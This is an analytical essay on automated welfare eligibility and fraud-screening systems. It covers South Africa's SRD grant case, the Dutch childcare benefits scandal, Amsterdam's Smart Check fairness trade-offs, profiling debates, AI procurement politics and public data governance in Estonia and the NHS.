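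The judge struck down both the database and bank checks, and concluded that the state had kept using them to reduce the number of recipients and save money. The Treasury had defended the bank check as the most reliable proof of income, and warned that without it the grant would in effect go to everyone. The bank check is the hardest part of the case, because the order leaves only the applicant's own declaration and questionnaire until the state designs a better check. The two groups had proposed a narrower order, which would have required the agency to report on how it could repair the bank check and to ignore the check's results until the court was satisfied. That would have protected applicants without ruling out a repaired version.

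Twala gave the government leave to appeal, and the Supreme Court of Appeal heard the case on 25 August 2026. According to allAfrica's *Government appeals ruling that R370 grant regulations are unconstitutional and unlawful*, the Treasury argued that he had wrongly treated the grant as a general remedy for poverty and assumed that the state should budget for about 18 million people. GroundUp's *Judges grill Treasury on SRD grant* reports the Treasury's estimate that meeting the two groups' demands would cost 93 to 139 billion rand a year. The agency's lawyer said that about 15 million people were on the system, and that replacing automated processing with human work would lead to "administrative paralysis".

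The groups' lawyer, Jason Brickhill, replied that the agency could keep its online system and add a counter for new applicants who can't use it. If the state can't afford everyone who qualifies, he argued, it should change the criteria openly. His argument is persuasive even to someone who shares the Treasury's worries about money. Parliament and voters can debate an income limit, whereas an online-only rule selects applicants partly by whether they have a phone, which nobody would propose as a criterion.

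Damons (2026), in *Decision on basic income support delayed until court ruling on SRD grant*, reported on 25 November that the court had not yet ruled on the SRD grant. About 8 million people receive the grant, which the government has extended to March 2028. The Treasury has insisted that the social development department wait for the ruling before taking a permanent income-support policy further.

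### Enrolment without an application in Portugal

Governments can also use linked data to find people who are entitled to support. Portugal has offered poorer households a discount on electricity since 2010 and on natural gas since 2011, but at first they had to apply for it and few did. The Portugal News puts the number at 110,000 households in 2015.

On 1 July 2016 the discount became automatic. According to *Energy Consumer Protection Policies*, a page by the Portuguese energy directorate (DGEG), the directorate takes customer data from energy companies, checks who is eligible, and produces the list of beneficiaries. The check uses tax and social security records. The discount comes off the bill, so the household doesn't have to do anything or even know that it exists.

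The number of families who benefit rose by roughly 400%, according to *ASET*, a case description from the European Institute of Public Administration, but automation was not the only cause. *Automatic assignment of the social electricity rate* (2016), on a website linked to the Left Bloc, the party that proposed the change, reports that the new law would also raise the income limits. Take-up was already growing, with almost 32,000 more households in the first three months of 2016. Still, the rise is so large that automatic enrolment probably accounts for much of it.

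A better measure would be the share of entitled households that get the discount, before and after the change. This is hard to obtain, partly because of privacy. Bastos, in a dissertation on the tariff, could not find data on who the beneficiaries were or which criterion they had met, because of conditions the data protection authority had imposed. Those conditions protect the households but also make it harder to find out whom the match misses. It is likely to miss a tenant whose landlord holds the electricity contract, for example.

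The method is the same kind of data linkage that SyRI used to look for fraud, and here too nobody asks the household first. A wrong match in Portugal may give a family a discount it isn't owed or leave it paying the full price as before, while in South Africa it can make someone lose the month's food money. Automatic enrolment also suits a discount on a bill better than a cash grant, which needs a working bank account or some other way to pay. In South Africa, 10% to 15% of approved applicants went unpaid each month.

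### Offline routes, personal help and overrides

Staffed offices seem to matter a good deal, even where people can apply by telephone or online. Manasi Deshpande and Yue Li found in *Who Is Screened Out?* (2019) that when the US Social Security Administration closed a field office, the number of people receiving disability benefits in the surrounding area fell by 16%, with a steeper drop among people with little education. Together with Indiana's losses, this is good evidence that removing in-person help excludes people. It is weaker evidence about what opening counters in South Africa would achieve, since most of the people missing from the grant may be missing for other reasons, such as the bank check. Expense is an objection to running several channels, but a trial in a few districts could show how many new people each counter brings in.

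The evidence on personal help with applications is better. *Take-Up and Targeting* (Finkelstein and Notowidigdo, 2019) reports a randomised trial with about 30,000 elderly people in Pennsylvania who probably qualified for SNAP but did not receive it. Within nine months, 6% of those who were not contacted had enrolled, compared with 11% of those who got a letter about their likely eligibility and 18% of those who also got an offer of help by telephone. The offer of help therefore raised enrolment more than the information did. Even so, 82% of the people offered both did not enrol, and those who enrolled because of the trial were less needy than the usual enrollee.

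South Africa's government told the appeal judges that it already offers self-help kiosks at the agency's offices, assistance by email and telephone, and community outreach. These services may reach many people, but listing them doesn't show that they do. A kiosk helps someone who doesn't own a phone, but it does little for someone who can't read the form unless a staff member helps.

The usual remedy for a failed identity check is an override, such as a code that lets a dealer serve a customer whose fingerprint is rejected. The Andhra Pradesh trial suggests that a system with a fallback can still reduce theft, although it didn't test the fallback separately. A dishonest dealer could record an override for someone who never came. To guard against this, the state could have an official outside the shop issue the code, and could telephone a sample of customers with recorded overrides to ask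 whether they got their grain. Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar reviewed a decade's work on biometric checks in India, and the first of their five recommendations is to build in safeguards.

None of these remedies helps an applicant whom South Africa's agency refuses because a cousin lent her money. She needs to be able to show that the payment was a loan. The regulations barred people from submitting new evidence on appeal, so the tribunal could only reconsider the information behind the refusal. *SRD grant battle reaches Supreme Court of Appeal* (Roberts, 2026) reports the two groups' figure that 99% of appeals fail, but because the tribunal could not consider new evidence, this is little guide to how many of the refusals were right. The government conceded in the High Court that the appeal process was too narrow and should allow further evidence. Allowing it would cost little, but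 the appeal would still come too late for the month in which she needed the money.

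## Value alignment: whose aims a system serves

The South African judge concluded that the state had kept its income checks partly to pay fewer people. If he was right, the checks served the government's aim, and the people who lost the grant had reason to object to that aim as well as to the errors.

In writing on digital government, value alignment is the fit between the aims built into a government system and the values of the people it serves. AI researchers usually use the term to mean, roughly, that a system does what its designers or users intend. A benefits model can do exactly what the ministry intended and still be badly aligned with the values of claimants, or of voters who never heard about it.

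A system can serve an aim that nobody wrote down. If an agency trains a model to find overpayments, the model will identify people who owe the agency money, although the same records could often reveal people whom the agency owes. An agency can also build in an aim through the figure its managers report each year.

Some disputes about values concern the aim itself. One official may want a benefits office to recover as much money as it can, while another wants it to make sure that families get support. Other disputes arise between people who share an aim. They may agree that the office should investigate only the applications that need it, but disagree about which groups should bear the inevitable mistakes. A rough test is whether perfect prediction would end the dispute. It would end most disputes about who bears the mistakes, because no mistakes would occur, but the two officials would still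 disagree about what to do about a mother who owes 500 euros.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Dutch parents get a benefit that covers part of their childcare costs. The tax administration's benefits office pays it in advance and works out the correct amount later. In 2013 Dutch media reported that gangs had brought Bulgarians to the Netherlands to claim benefits and then leave. Sennay Ghebreab, a professor of AI at the University of Amsterdam, told the university in an interview that this affair was one of the incidents that led to stricter checks.

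The benefits office introduced a risk classification model the same year, which Amnesty International described in *Xenophobic Machines* (2021). The model learned from past applications that officials had judged correct or incorrect, and gave each new one a risk score. An official then examined the highest-scoring applications, with no information about why they had scored so high. Not having Dutch nationality was one of the indicators that raised an applicant's score.

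The Dutch data protection authority reported in 2020 that the office had used nationality unlawfully in three ways. It had kept the second nationalities of about 1.4 million Dutch citizens after it no longer needed them, had used nationality as an indicator in the risk model, and had used it to look for organised fraud. The office had to know whether applicants were living in the country lawfully, since the benefit depends on that, but it could have checked this without treating a foreign passport as a sign of fraud.

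In December 2021 the authority fined the tax administration 2.75 million euros. In April 2022 it fined the administration another 3.7 million euros for a separate blacklist of about 270,000 suspected fraudsters.

The repayment rule was the main reason families were ruined. Suppose a mother's childcare costs €10,000 a year, of which the benefit covers €8,000 and she must pay €2,000, but she can prove she paid only €1,500 of her share. A proportionate rule would give her 80% of the €9,500 she can account for, which is €7,600. She would then repay €400. The office instead held that a parent who could not prove her full contribution had no right to any benefit, so she had to repay all €8,000, which is 20 times as much. The country's highest administrative court accepted this all-or-nothing reading of the law until October 2019.

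Parents could also come under suspicion without being flagged by the risk model. A fraud team stopped payments to whole groups of parents because they used the same childminding agency, and in 2017 the National Ombudsman criticised its treatment of 232 such families. Removing nationality from the model would have changed which parents the office checked, but a Dutch parent with €500 of missing receipts would still have owed €8,000. The rule was cruel even when the office calculated the debt correctly, as it often did, whereas Robodebt's calculations were wrong.

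This was a conflict over aims. According to *Xenophobic Machines*, the anti-fraud work had to bring in enough money to cover its own cost, which gave the office a reason to prefer large debts. But Parliament had demanded toughness after 2013, so officials were not simply defying the public. Many voters probably supported strict checks in general and were appalled when they learned what these did to particular families. The parliamentary committee that investigated the scandal blamed lawmakers and judges as well as the tax administration in its December 2020 report, *Unprecedented Injustice*. The cabinet resigned on 15 January 2021.

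Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) reports that nearly 35,000 parents were wrongly accused, most of them migrants or the children of migrants. The state promised recognised victims at least €30,000 each, with more for those who had lost more. According to 1848.nl's *Voortgangsrapportage hersteloperatie toeslagen over de periode januari t/m juni 2026 (23e VGR)* (2026), a progress letter from September, officials have finished nearly all the full assessments of parents' cases and are now working on claims for additional damage.

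That work is slow. Hart van Nederland's *Toeslagenherstel dreigt weer te vertragen, staatssecretaris grijpt opnieuw in* (2026) reports that a foundation handling many of these claims completes about 300 a month. It would need to complete at least 675 a month for all eligible parents to get an offer by the end of 2027. NPO Radio 1's *Staatssecretaris toeslagenaffaire Palmen wil zichzelf overbodig maken* adds that thousands of objections are still open and that the budget is heading towards 12 billion euros.

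The compensation scheme has also made the opposite mistake, paying parents who were not victims. In June 2026 the newspaper NRC reported, based on seven sources and internal documents, that there were at least 20,000 such parents, according to NL Times' *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say* (2026). Each received at least €30,000 and will not have to repay it, as Hart van Nederland's *Duizenden toeslagenouders kregen onterecht compensatie, hoeven niets terug te betalen* (2026) reports, so the total is at least €600 million. Senior officials and politicians had ignored internal warnings. Paying quickly and asking few questions was defensible after years of demanding receipts, but the extra cases delayed help for real victims.

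### Amsterdam's attempt at a fair model

Amsterdam began designing Smart Check, its model for screening welfare applications, in 2019, the year the childcare scandal became national news. Caseworkers read every application and sent suspicious ones to investigators, who could demand bank statements, summon applicants or visit their homes. More than half of these investigations found nothing wrong. The city wanted the model to choose which applications to investigate, so that investigators would look into fewer people but find problems in a larger share of cases. The city hoped to save 2.4 million euros a year and keep up to 125 people out of debt collection.

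The fullest analysis of Smart Check, Amsterdam's welfare fraud model, is *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, by the investigative journalism group Lighthouse Reports. The city gave the group the model and ran the group's tests on the confidential data. Smart Check used 15 features, including the number of addresses an applicant had registered. It left out gender, nationality, age and postcodes, which can stand in for ethnicity. The model combined the features into a score, and applications that scored above 0.56 went to an investigator.

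The city trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations, labelled by whether the case had been worth investigating. City officials admitted that these labels depended partly on interpretation. "Worth investigating" is also much broader than fraud, since it includes applications with honest mistakes.

In May 2022 the city tested the first version on recent applications, without consequences for the applicants. The table compares its results for people with and without Dutch nationality. "Blameless" means the experts who checked the results saw no need for an investigation.

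| Measure | Non-Dutch | Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants flagged | 53.04% | 34.58% |
| Share of flagged applicants who were blameless | 33.33% | 39.60% |
| Share of blameless applicants flagged | 43.88% | 25.86% |
| Blameless flagged applicants as a share of all applicants | 17.68% | 13.70% |

Someone could use these figures to argue that the model was biased against either group. Innocent non-Dutch applicants were much more likely to be flagged than innocent Dutch applicants. But flags against Dutch applicants were more likely to be wrong, so the model seems to have flagged Dutch people on weaker evidence.

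### Why the measures conflict

The conflict comes from a difference in base rates, which the table doesn't show but which anyone can work out from it. Let *F* be the share of a group that the model flags, *d* the share of those flags that are wrong, and *f* the share of blameless people flagged. The group's wrongly flagged members are *Fd* of the whole group. They are also *f* of the blameless part, which is 1 − *b* if *b* is the base rate. Therefore

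$$Fd=f(1-b)\qquad\text{and}\qquad b=1-\frac{Fd}{f}$$

For non-Dutch applicants this gives

$$b=1-\frac{0.5304\times0.3333}{0.4388}\approx 0.60$$

and for Dutch applicants

$$b=1-\frac{0.3458\times0.3960}{0.2586}\approx 0.47$$

Experts judged about 60% of the non-Dutch applications in the test data to be worth investigating, compared with 47% of the Dutch ones. Non-Dutch applicants may have made more mistakes, for example because the rules on foreign assets are complicated, or the experts may have been quicker to suspect foreigners. The figures can't show which explanation is correct.

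The same formula proves that the three measures cannot all be equal across the two groups. If *F*, *d* and *f* were the same for both groups, the right-hand side would be the same too, and so would the base rate *b*, but the base rates differ. The only exception is a model that never flags a blameless person, because *d* and *f* are then both zero and the formula no longer restricts anything. *Fair Prediction with Disparate Impact*, by Alexandra Chouldechova, and *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, by Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan, contain closely related proofs. Both were published around 2016, during an argument about scores that American courts use to predict reoffending.

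The proof rules out equality on every measure at once, but all the gaps can still shrink. It therefore doesn't support Lighthouse Reports' stronger claim that reducing bias by one definition will always increase it by another. Suppose a better model caught 90% of the applications worth investigating and flagged 10% of the blameless ones, in both groups, with the base rates unchanged.

| Measure | Gap in Smart Check's test | Gap with the better model |
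|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants flagged | 18.5 points | 10.1 points |
| Share of flagged applicants who were blameless | 6.3 points | 4.1 points |
| Share of blameless applicants flagged | 18.0 points | 0 points |

Nobody loses under any of the three definitions. Amsterdam had no such model, and the choices are harder when the ability to predict is fixed. Even then, some of the measures can still improve together. If the city had flagged fewer of the borderline non-Dutch applicants, the gaps in the first and third rows would have narrowed. The gap in the second row would have widened, because flags against non-Dutch applicants were already right more often.

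A model that predicted perfectly would still flag 60% of non-Dutch applicants and 47% of Dutch ones. Someone who objects to this difference is disputing the model's aim, perhaps because they think the labels or the rules behind them are unfair, and greater accuracy would not resolve the objection.

### Reweighting and the pilot

Amsterdam chose to compare groups by the share of all their members who were wrongly flagged (the last row of the first table), because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. It thought the share of flags that were wrong measured efficiency more than harm to vulnerable groups.

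This choice is reasonable, but it can treat blameless applicants unequally. If 15% of all applicants in each group were wrongly flagged, the city would meet its standard exactly. But only 40% of the non-Dutch applicants in the test were blameless, compared with 53% of the Dutch, so a blameless non-Dutch applicant would have a 37% chance of being flagged and a blameless Dutch applicant a 28% chance. Blameless applicants would presumably care more about that chance than about their group's average.

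By the city's standard, the first model was about 30% more likely to wrongly flag non-Dutch applicants than Dutch ones, and almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one. The city responded by reweighting the training data. For example, if investigators had labelled 60 of 100 non-Western applicants and 45 of 100 Western applicants as worth investigating, the usual method would count each of the 60 as 0.875 of a case and each of the 45 as 1.17, making the total 52.5 in both groups. It would adjust the weights of applicants not labelled this way in the opposite direction. Inferring nationality from details such as the number of addresses would then no longer improve the model's predictions on the weighted data.

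Reweighting corrects the data if the original difference came from prejudiced investigators, but if the difference was real, reweighting teaches the model something false in order to share the burden more evenly. The city could not be sure which was the case, and label error presents the same difficulty.

In tests, the method gave Western and non-Western applicants almost the same share of false positives, and the model seemed about 20% more accurate than caseworkers. But the gap in the share of flags that were wrong grew substantially, and so did the gap between full-time parents and other applicants, which the city had not examined.

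In 2023, the city ran nearly 1,600 real applications through the reweighted model, and its biases reversed. Dutch applicants were now more likely to be wrongly flagged than non-Dutch ones, and women were 22% more likely to be wrongly flagged than men. The model also led to more investigations instead of fewer, and was hardly better than caseworkers at picking the right cases. In late November, Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot.

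The extra investigations have a likely explanation. More than half of the training cases were worth investigating, while caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people. Suppose the real share was 7% and the model was otherwise sound. A score of 0.56, learned where half the cases were worth investigating, would then correspond to odds of

$$\frac{0.56}{0.44}\times\frac{0.07}{0.93}\approx 0.096$$

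or a chance of about 9%. To flag only people with a 56% chance, the city would have had to raise the cut-off to about 0.94. Lighthouse Reports also thinks the cut-off was too low, and that raising it would have been easy.

The reversal is harder to explain. Reweighting may have overcorrected for nationality, but the city had not reweighted by gender. Chance may explain part of the reversal. If 800 women and 800 men applied and the model wrongly flagged 10% of them, a 22% gap would mean 88 women and 72 men, and a gap at least that large would arise by chance nearly one time in five. If the model wrongly flagged 20%, chance would be a much less plausible explanation. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, wanted another 12 months of testing. More data could help a city tell whether a model discriminates, but there is good reason not to collect it from people who need money for food.

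### Who decided on the aim

Amsterdam's Participation Council, a 15-member body of benefit recipients, advocates and others, had rejected the project before any of these tests. Officials met the council three times from autumn 2021, according to the Pulitzer Center. The members got the city to drop some variables, including age, but in March 2022 they called for an end to the experiment. They argued that it affected fundamental rights and was disproportionate, since only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

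The elected city council had less influence. Its members learned of Smart Check in March 2023, after years of development and the same month the pilot was due to begin. Elisabeth IJmker, a Green councillor, felt the city was informing them rather than consulting them. She thought they should have debated what counts as bias, and when profiling is justified, before the city's data scientists had to settle both questions in code.

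Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, objected to Smart Check's aim. He asked why Amsterdam didn't build an algorithm to find people who were entitled to welfare but had not applied, much as Portugal does with its electricity discount. That algorithm would have required similar technical work and might have cost about as much to build as Smart Check (roughly 535,000 euros, including 35,000 for a review by Deloitte), but it would have increased the welfare bill.

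### The argument that risk profiling is inherently discriminatory

If a careful city could not make a fair model, perhaps nobody can. Amnesty International's *Automating Suspicion* (2026) defends that conclusion for policing, migration and social security. Amnesty defines risk profiling as estimating how likely individuals or groups are to break a rule. Its argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Nobody can observe a person's risk of committing fraud, so agencies use substitutes such as past findings of fraud.
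2. Those findings depend on whom officials chose to check, and on wider inequality, so marginalised groups are over-represented in them.
3. A risk score judges people by their resemblance to past offenders, and therefore exposes members of those groups to more suspicion whatever they have done themselves.
4. Technical corrections can't remove this, because its causes lie in society and in the choice of what to predict.
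5. The harm can be severe, and there is remarkably little published evidence that profiling works, so governments can't justify the unequal treatment and should stop.

The premise about past findings is strong, and the training data for Smart Check illustrate it well. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* mentions a worse case from Rotterdam, where a model ranked welfare recipients partly on their clothing and their fluency in Dutch. The premise about resemblance has clearer limits. Despite its errors, HMRC's travel match relied on evidence about each family's own trips, so it probably wasn't risk profiling under Amnesty's definition, which concerns decisions based mainly on group probabilities.

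The claim about corrections is too strong as a general rule. An agency could investigate a random sample and train its model on the results, which would remove the effect of earlier officials' choices about whom to check. Amnesty rejects this remedy too, and a random sample would still contain the prejudices of whoever judges the cases and the effects of rules that some groups find harder to follow. But how much bias remains depends on the system. Discrimination law also usually allows a measure with unequal effects if it serves a legitimate aim by proportionate means. The argument therefore supports making agencies prove their case, and expecting most to fail, better than it supports the word "inherently".

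### The State Commission's call to stop

The Dutch parliament asked for a State Commission against Discrimination and Racism partly because of the childcare scandal. The commission's task included examining the whole government for discrimination and ethnic profiling, according to its final report (Staatscommissie tegen Discriminatie en Racisme, 2026). Its advice on profiling, *Principes voor profilering* (May 2026), called on the government to stop current and planned uses of data-driven profiling and to limit its further spread. The commission recommended that agencies check people at random or check everyone.

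Much of the commission's reasoning resembles Amnesty's, but it adds that the effects of profiling can accumulate. The tax office, the municipality and the student finance agency may each conclude that their own profile is proportionate, without seeing that all three place the same people under suspicion. If the government insists on profiling, the commission therefore wants a central supervisor to test each system beforehand and watch for this combined effect. The government would also have to prove that the profile is necessary and does not discriminate.

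The commission also warns that profiling could increase rule-breaking, because people outside the profile learn that nobody checks them. Suppose 10% of a high-risk group of 1,000 people cheat, and 5% of the other 9,000. An agency moves most of its checks to the high-risk group, where cheating falls to 9%, but cheating in the larger group rises to 5.5%. The agency will catch more cheats, but there will also be 35 more of them overall, with 10 fewer in the high-risk group and 45 more in the larger one. We don't know whether people respond like this, and the commission presents it only as a theoretical possibility.

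The government has not yet responded. On 10 June the member of parliament Beckerman (2026) proposed in *Motie van het lid Beckerman* that it carry out the commission's recommendations. In July the interior minister promised a response to the advice on profiling together with the final report, in Ministerie van BZK's *Brief van de minister van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties* (2026). The minister's next progress letter, Ministerie van BZK's *Voortgangsbrief discriminatie en racisme oktober 2026* (2026), still dealt with planning that response.

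The student finance agency DUO had to apologise and repay fines after its fraud checks fell mainly on students with a migration background. It is now building a new selection system. Delta's *Commission* reports that the system will undergo an independent audit before use, which is closer to the commission's fallback position than to its main advice.

### Human bias and the price of random checks

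Critics of a ban reply that people are biased too. Amsterdam is one of the few places that measured this, and found that its caseworkers were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals. The city went back to relying on caseworkers when it stopped the Smart Check pilot. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on Smart Check, told Pulitzer Center that going back was also a decision, and that it kept a process with known biases. The city has promised a report on its caseworkers' biases but has postponed it several times.

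That criticism of Amsterdam is fair, but it is weaker against the State Commission, which doesn't want caseworkers to select people by instinct either. Selecting people by lottery avoids bias against women or foreigners at that stage, although the official who then investigates the case may be biased.

The more serious objection to random checks is that they find fewer problems per check than any selection method that predicts better than chance. Ghebreab, who co-chaired the commission's work on profiling, told UvA that research shows random sampling to be at least as effective. That can be true of deterring fraud or keeping public trust, but he seems to overstate his case when the aim is to find problems.

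The number of investigations saved depends on the method. In Smart Check's test data, 67% of flags against non-Dutch applicants were right, compared with 60% of random checks. Finding 100 cases worth investigating would have taken 150 flagged applications or about 168 random ones. For Dutch applicants, the figures are 166 and 213. These savings are small for the effort involved. HMRC's travel match saved far more, as 54% of its trial investigations found an ineligible family. If about 2% of all families were ineligible, random checks would need 50 investigations to find one, while the match needed fewer than two.

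Those 50 investigations would also disturb 49 eligible families. A lottery spreads the burden of checks evenly but can make it much larger, so its fairness depends on how unpleasant a check is. Until 2007, Amsterdam visited every applicant at home, which treated them equally but was probably unwelcome to most. Asking every applicant for one bank statement would be less intrusive.

An agency that wants to keep a profile could reserve some of its checks for people chosen at random. It would then know the base rate in each group and whether the profile outperforms random selection by enough to justify keeping it. Many agencies would probably learn that their profile is closer to Smart Check than to the travel match. The commission complains that agencies often don't investigate this or don't publish the results.

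### Values in purchased models

Amsterdam could at least choose its own measure of fairness. When a public body buys a large language model, the developer has already made many such choices. In July 2025 President Trump issued the order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which requires US agencies to buy only language models that follow the principles of truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. Under the neutrality principle, developers may not deliberately build partisan or ideological judgements into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. The order specifically names diversity, equity and inclusion as an ideology to exclude. In December 2025 the White House budget office told agencies to write the principles into contracts. Agencies have good reason to object if a supplier secretly slants its model, but a government also chooses values when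 it tells suppliers which ideas count as ideology. Neutrality is also hard to define for questions like the one Amsterdam faced, because a model asked whether Smart Check was fair could truthfully answer yes or no depending on the measure.

Suppliers may also want to limit what a government does with their models. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, sought assurances that the Pentagon would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions and designated the company a supply-chain risk. On 25 September 2026 a federal appeals court upheld the designation by 2–1, and The Next Web reports that Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case. According to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the majority accepted that the company's ability to influence its models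 was a security risk, while a court in California had found a parallel designation to be unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. Anthropic is not elected, and a military can't easily depend on software whose maker may object to a mission. But voters have not approved mass surveillance, and a contract between a ministry and a company is a poor way to decide whether to allow it. Congress could set the limits by law, which would bind the Pentagon whichever model it bought.

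## Information ownership and blockchain records

A government that buys software also has to agree with the supplier on who controls the data. In law, personal data are rarely anyone's property, but people usually discuss control as a question of ownership. Patients talk about "my records", for example, and ministers promise that public data will stay in public hands.

A person can't own a fact such as her date of birth in the way she owns a bicycle. She can stop other people from riding the bicycle, sell it, and get it back from a thief, but her mother, her school and her doctor all know her date of birth and could not give it back. In *Oxford v Moss* (1979), English judges held that a student who took an exam paper to read, intending to return it, had not stolen the information on it, because confidential information was not property under the law of theft.

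A few laws use the language of property. New Hampshire makes the medical information in a hospital's records the patient's property. EU law lets the maker of a database stop others from copying it, but this right protects whoever paid for the database, not the people described in it.

### The powers within ownership

Owning a bicycle gives a person several powers over it at once, while data protection law grants the corresponding powers over data separately. The table shows which powers the GDPR gives a person and how far she can use them against a tax office.

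| Power | What the GDPR gives her | Against a tax office |
|---|---|---|
| See | A copy of her data, with the purposes and recipients | Usually applies, with exceptions such as investigations |
| Correct | Correction of wrong data | Applies |
| Restrict | A freeze on most uses while the office checks a disputed fact | Applies |
| Delete | Erasure, for example when nobody needs the data any longer | Not while the office needs the data for a legal duty or public task |
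| Move | Her data in a form another organisation's computers can read | Rarely, as this covers only data processed by consent or under a contract |
| Profit | Nothing | Nothing |

The powers she lacks are mostly those that would let her withdraw her records. That is reasonable for taxes, since people who owe money would have a reason to delete their files. But being unable to withdraw records makes correction much more important, because people need some way to fix false ones.

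Some writers want people to be paid when others profit from their data. The sums would usually be small, because one record is worth little until somebody combines it with many others. If a drug company paid £50 million to study the records of 50 million patients, each patient would get £1. A health service could do more with the £50 million than the patients could with a pound each. Payment would also tempt poorer people to give up more privacy than richer people would.

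### The individual, the state and the community

The case for giving individuals these powers is that they suffer if someone misuses the data. But many records concern several people. A genetic test reveals something about a patient's sister, and a child protection file describes a mother, a father and perhaps the neighbour who reported them. If each of them could delete the file, one could destroy evidence that another needs.

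A different answer treats the state as a trustee that holds the data for the public's benefit rather than its own. This suits registers that other people rely on, since a house buyer, for example, needs to know who owns the house whether or not the seller wants to reveal it. However, citizens can't easily replace a tax office, whereas the beneficiaries of an ordinary trust can ask a court to replace a bad trustee. The state also has its own interests in the data, such as collecting money or deporting people, as the American transfers of tax records showed. Calling the state a trustee therefore achieves little unless a court or regulator can enforce its duty to the public.

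Indigenous data sovereignty is the claim that Indigenous peoples have a collective right to govern data about their members, lands and resources. The case of the Havasupai, who live in the Grand Canyon, shows why individual consent may not be enough. From 1990, researchers at Arizona State University took blood from members of the tribe, who understood that it was for research on diabetes. Researchers later used the samples to study schizophrenia, inbreeding and ancient migration. The tribe sued, and in 2010 the university agreed to pay 41 members a total of $700,000 and return the samples. The migration research conflicted with the tribe's account of its own origins, so it also affected members who had never given blood.

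The Global Indigenous Data Alliance published the CARE principles (collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility, ethics) in 2019. The alliance meant them to complement the FAIR principles for scientific data (findable, accessible, interoperable, reusable), which are about making data easy to share and don't deal with who gains from it.

Governments have begun to act on such ideas. Only about 68% of Māori responded to New Zealand's 2018 census, and the statistics office judged the answers on tribal affiliation too poor to publish as official statistics. It then worked with Māori leaders to produce estimates from the census and other government data. The tribes needed more data about themselves for planning, and they also wanted more control over it.

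Community control raises the problem of who speaks for the community. A tribal council may refuse a study that a member with a rare disease wants to join, and many members live in cities far from the council. The CARE principles don't settle such disputes. The case for a community's authority is strong when the findings will describe the group as a whole, but much weaker for one member's benefit file, because that member has the most at stake.

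### Estonia's separate registers and access log

Estonia leaves most of these powers with the state, but it divides the data among many offices, each keeping the records it is responsible for, and lets people see some of what officials do with the data. The law forbids creating a second database to collect the same data.

The offices exchange records through software called X-Road. When a benefits office needs a child's date of birth, its gateway server signs and encrypts a request and sends it straight to the population register's server. That server checks whether the benefits office may ask this kind of question and returns a signed answer. Both servers keep a time-stamped record of the exchange, and no central computer stores the contents. The software company Nortal explains that a joint Estonian and Finnish institute has developed the core of X-Road since 2018, and that anyone can read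 the code. (Journalists often call X-Road a blockchain. The institute has published a correction.)

Citizens can see part of this traffic in the Data Tracker on the state's web portal. Plantera, in *With the data tracker, visibility prevents misuse*, explains that they can log in and see who has accessed their data in government registers, and when. According to the Information System Authority's *Data tracker*, the registers have to record this access in a standard way and use X-Road.

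Most registers don't take part in the data tracker. Daily Baltic's *Estonia moves to expand data tracker to 300 databases* (2026) reports that the tracker is voluntary and covers 22 databases, nine years after it started. In November 2026 the government approved a bill that would extend it to about 300, including those of the police and the security service. Under the bill, people under state surveillance would learn of it only after the proceedings end.

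A log also depends on somebody reading it. If a share *c* of people check theirs and would recognise an improper query, an official who looks up *n* people without good reason gets noticed with probability

$$1-(1-c)^n$$

With *c* at 2%, an official who looks up 200 people has a 98% chance of being noticed, but one who looks up a single person has only a 2% chance. The log should therefore expose habitual snooping more reliably than a single search for a former partner, although the former partner may have more reason than most to check. The justice minister, Liisa Pakosta, says the tracker has helped identify several cases of misuse and a cyberattack.

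Knowing who viewed a person's data doesn't establish whether they were allowed to see it. Estonian officials can query people's bank accounts through a system called the enforcement register. According to Daily Baltic's *Parliament approves rules for financial intelligence unit to regain bank-data access* (2026), an inspection found that the Financial Intelligence Unit had obtained bank statements this way without an adequate legal basis. Pakosta suspended the unit's access in summer 2025. The Chancellor of Justice, who reviews whether laws and officials respect people's rights, argued that parliament should decide which agencies may see statements. In October 2026, parliament passed rules for restoring the unit's access. The finance minister thought that cutting the unit off for over a year had been disproportionate.

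The same register also provides a rare example of agencies being penalised for avoiding the log. Agencies could use the register on condition that account holders could see their queries from 1 October 2026. Daily Baltic's *Estonia suspends police agencies' access to enforcement register* (2026) reports that the tax board and the bailiffs connected in time, but the police and the security service did not, and the ministry ordered their access closed. According to Daily Baltic's *Kapo seeks restored access to enforcement register* (2026), the head of the security service replied that the law doesn't require it to use the tracker for security work or vetting, and that it had stopped making queries for criminal cases. He may be right about the law, in which case the log will be weakest for security work and vetting, which citizens have the fewest other ways to check.

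Keeping data in separate registers limits how much one break-in can expose, but each register can still be large. In 2021 a man in Tallinn downloaded 286,438 identity photos through a flaw in a state service. X-Road also makes it quick to join records whenever the law allows it, so the protection comes from the rules on who may request which data.

### Palantir and the National Health Service

While the Estonian examples concern officials, the bigger dispute in England is about a company. In November 2023, NHS England, which runs the country's National Health Service, gave a contract worth up to £330 million over seven years to a group of firms led by the American company Palantir. The firms run the Federated Data Platform, which connects records that hospitals hold in different systems. For example, a hospital can use it to match patients on the waiting list with free operating theatres.

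*What's happening with the NHS Federated Data Platform?* (Powell, 2026), a briefing for members of parliament, explains that the platform sits on top of existing records without copying them all into one database. Each hospital trust and regional planning board has its own version, and NHS England has a national one. Local bodies remove names and NHS numbers before sharing data nationally.

Data protection law separates the controller, which decides why and how to use data, from the processor, which handles data on the controller's behalf. Each trust, each board and NHS England is the controller of the data in its own version of the platform, and Palantir is a processor. NHS England says Palantir may use the data only on the NHS's instructions and not for its own purposes. Palantir can't lawfully sell the records or decide to reuse them. It earns a fee for working with them and gains experience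 of hospitals that may help it win other customers.

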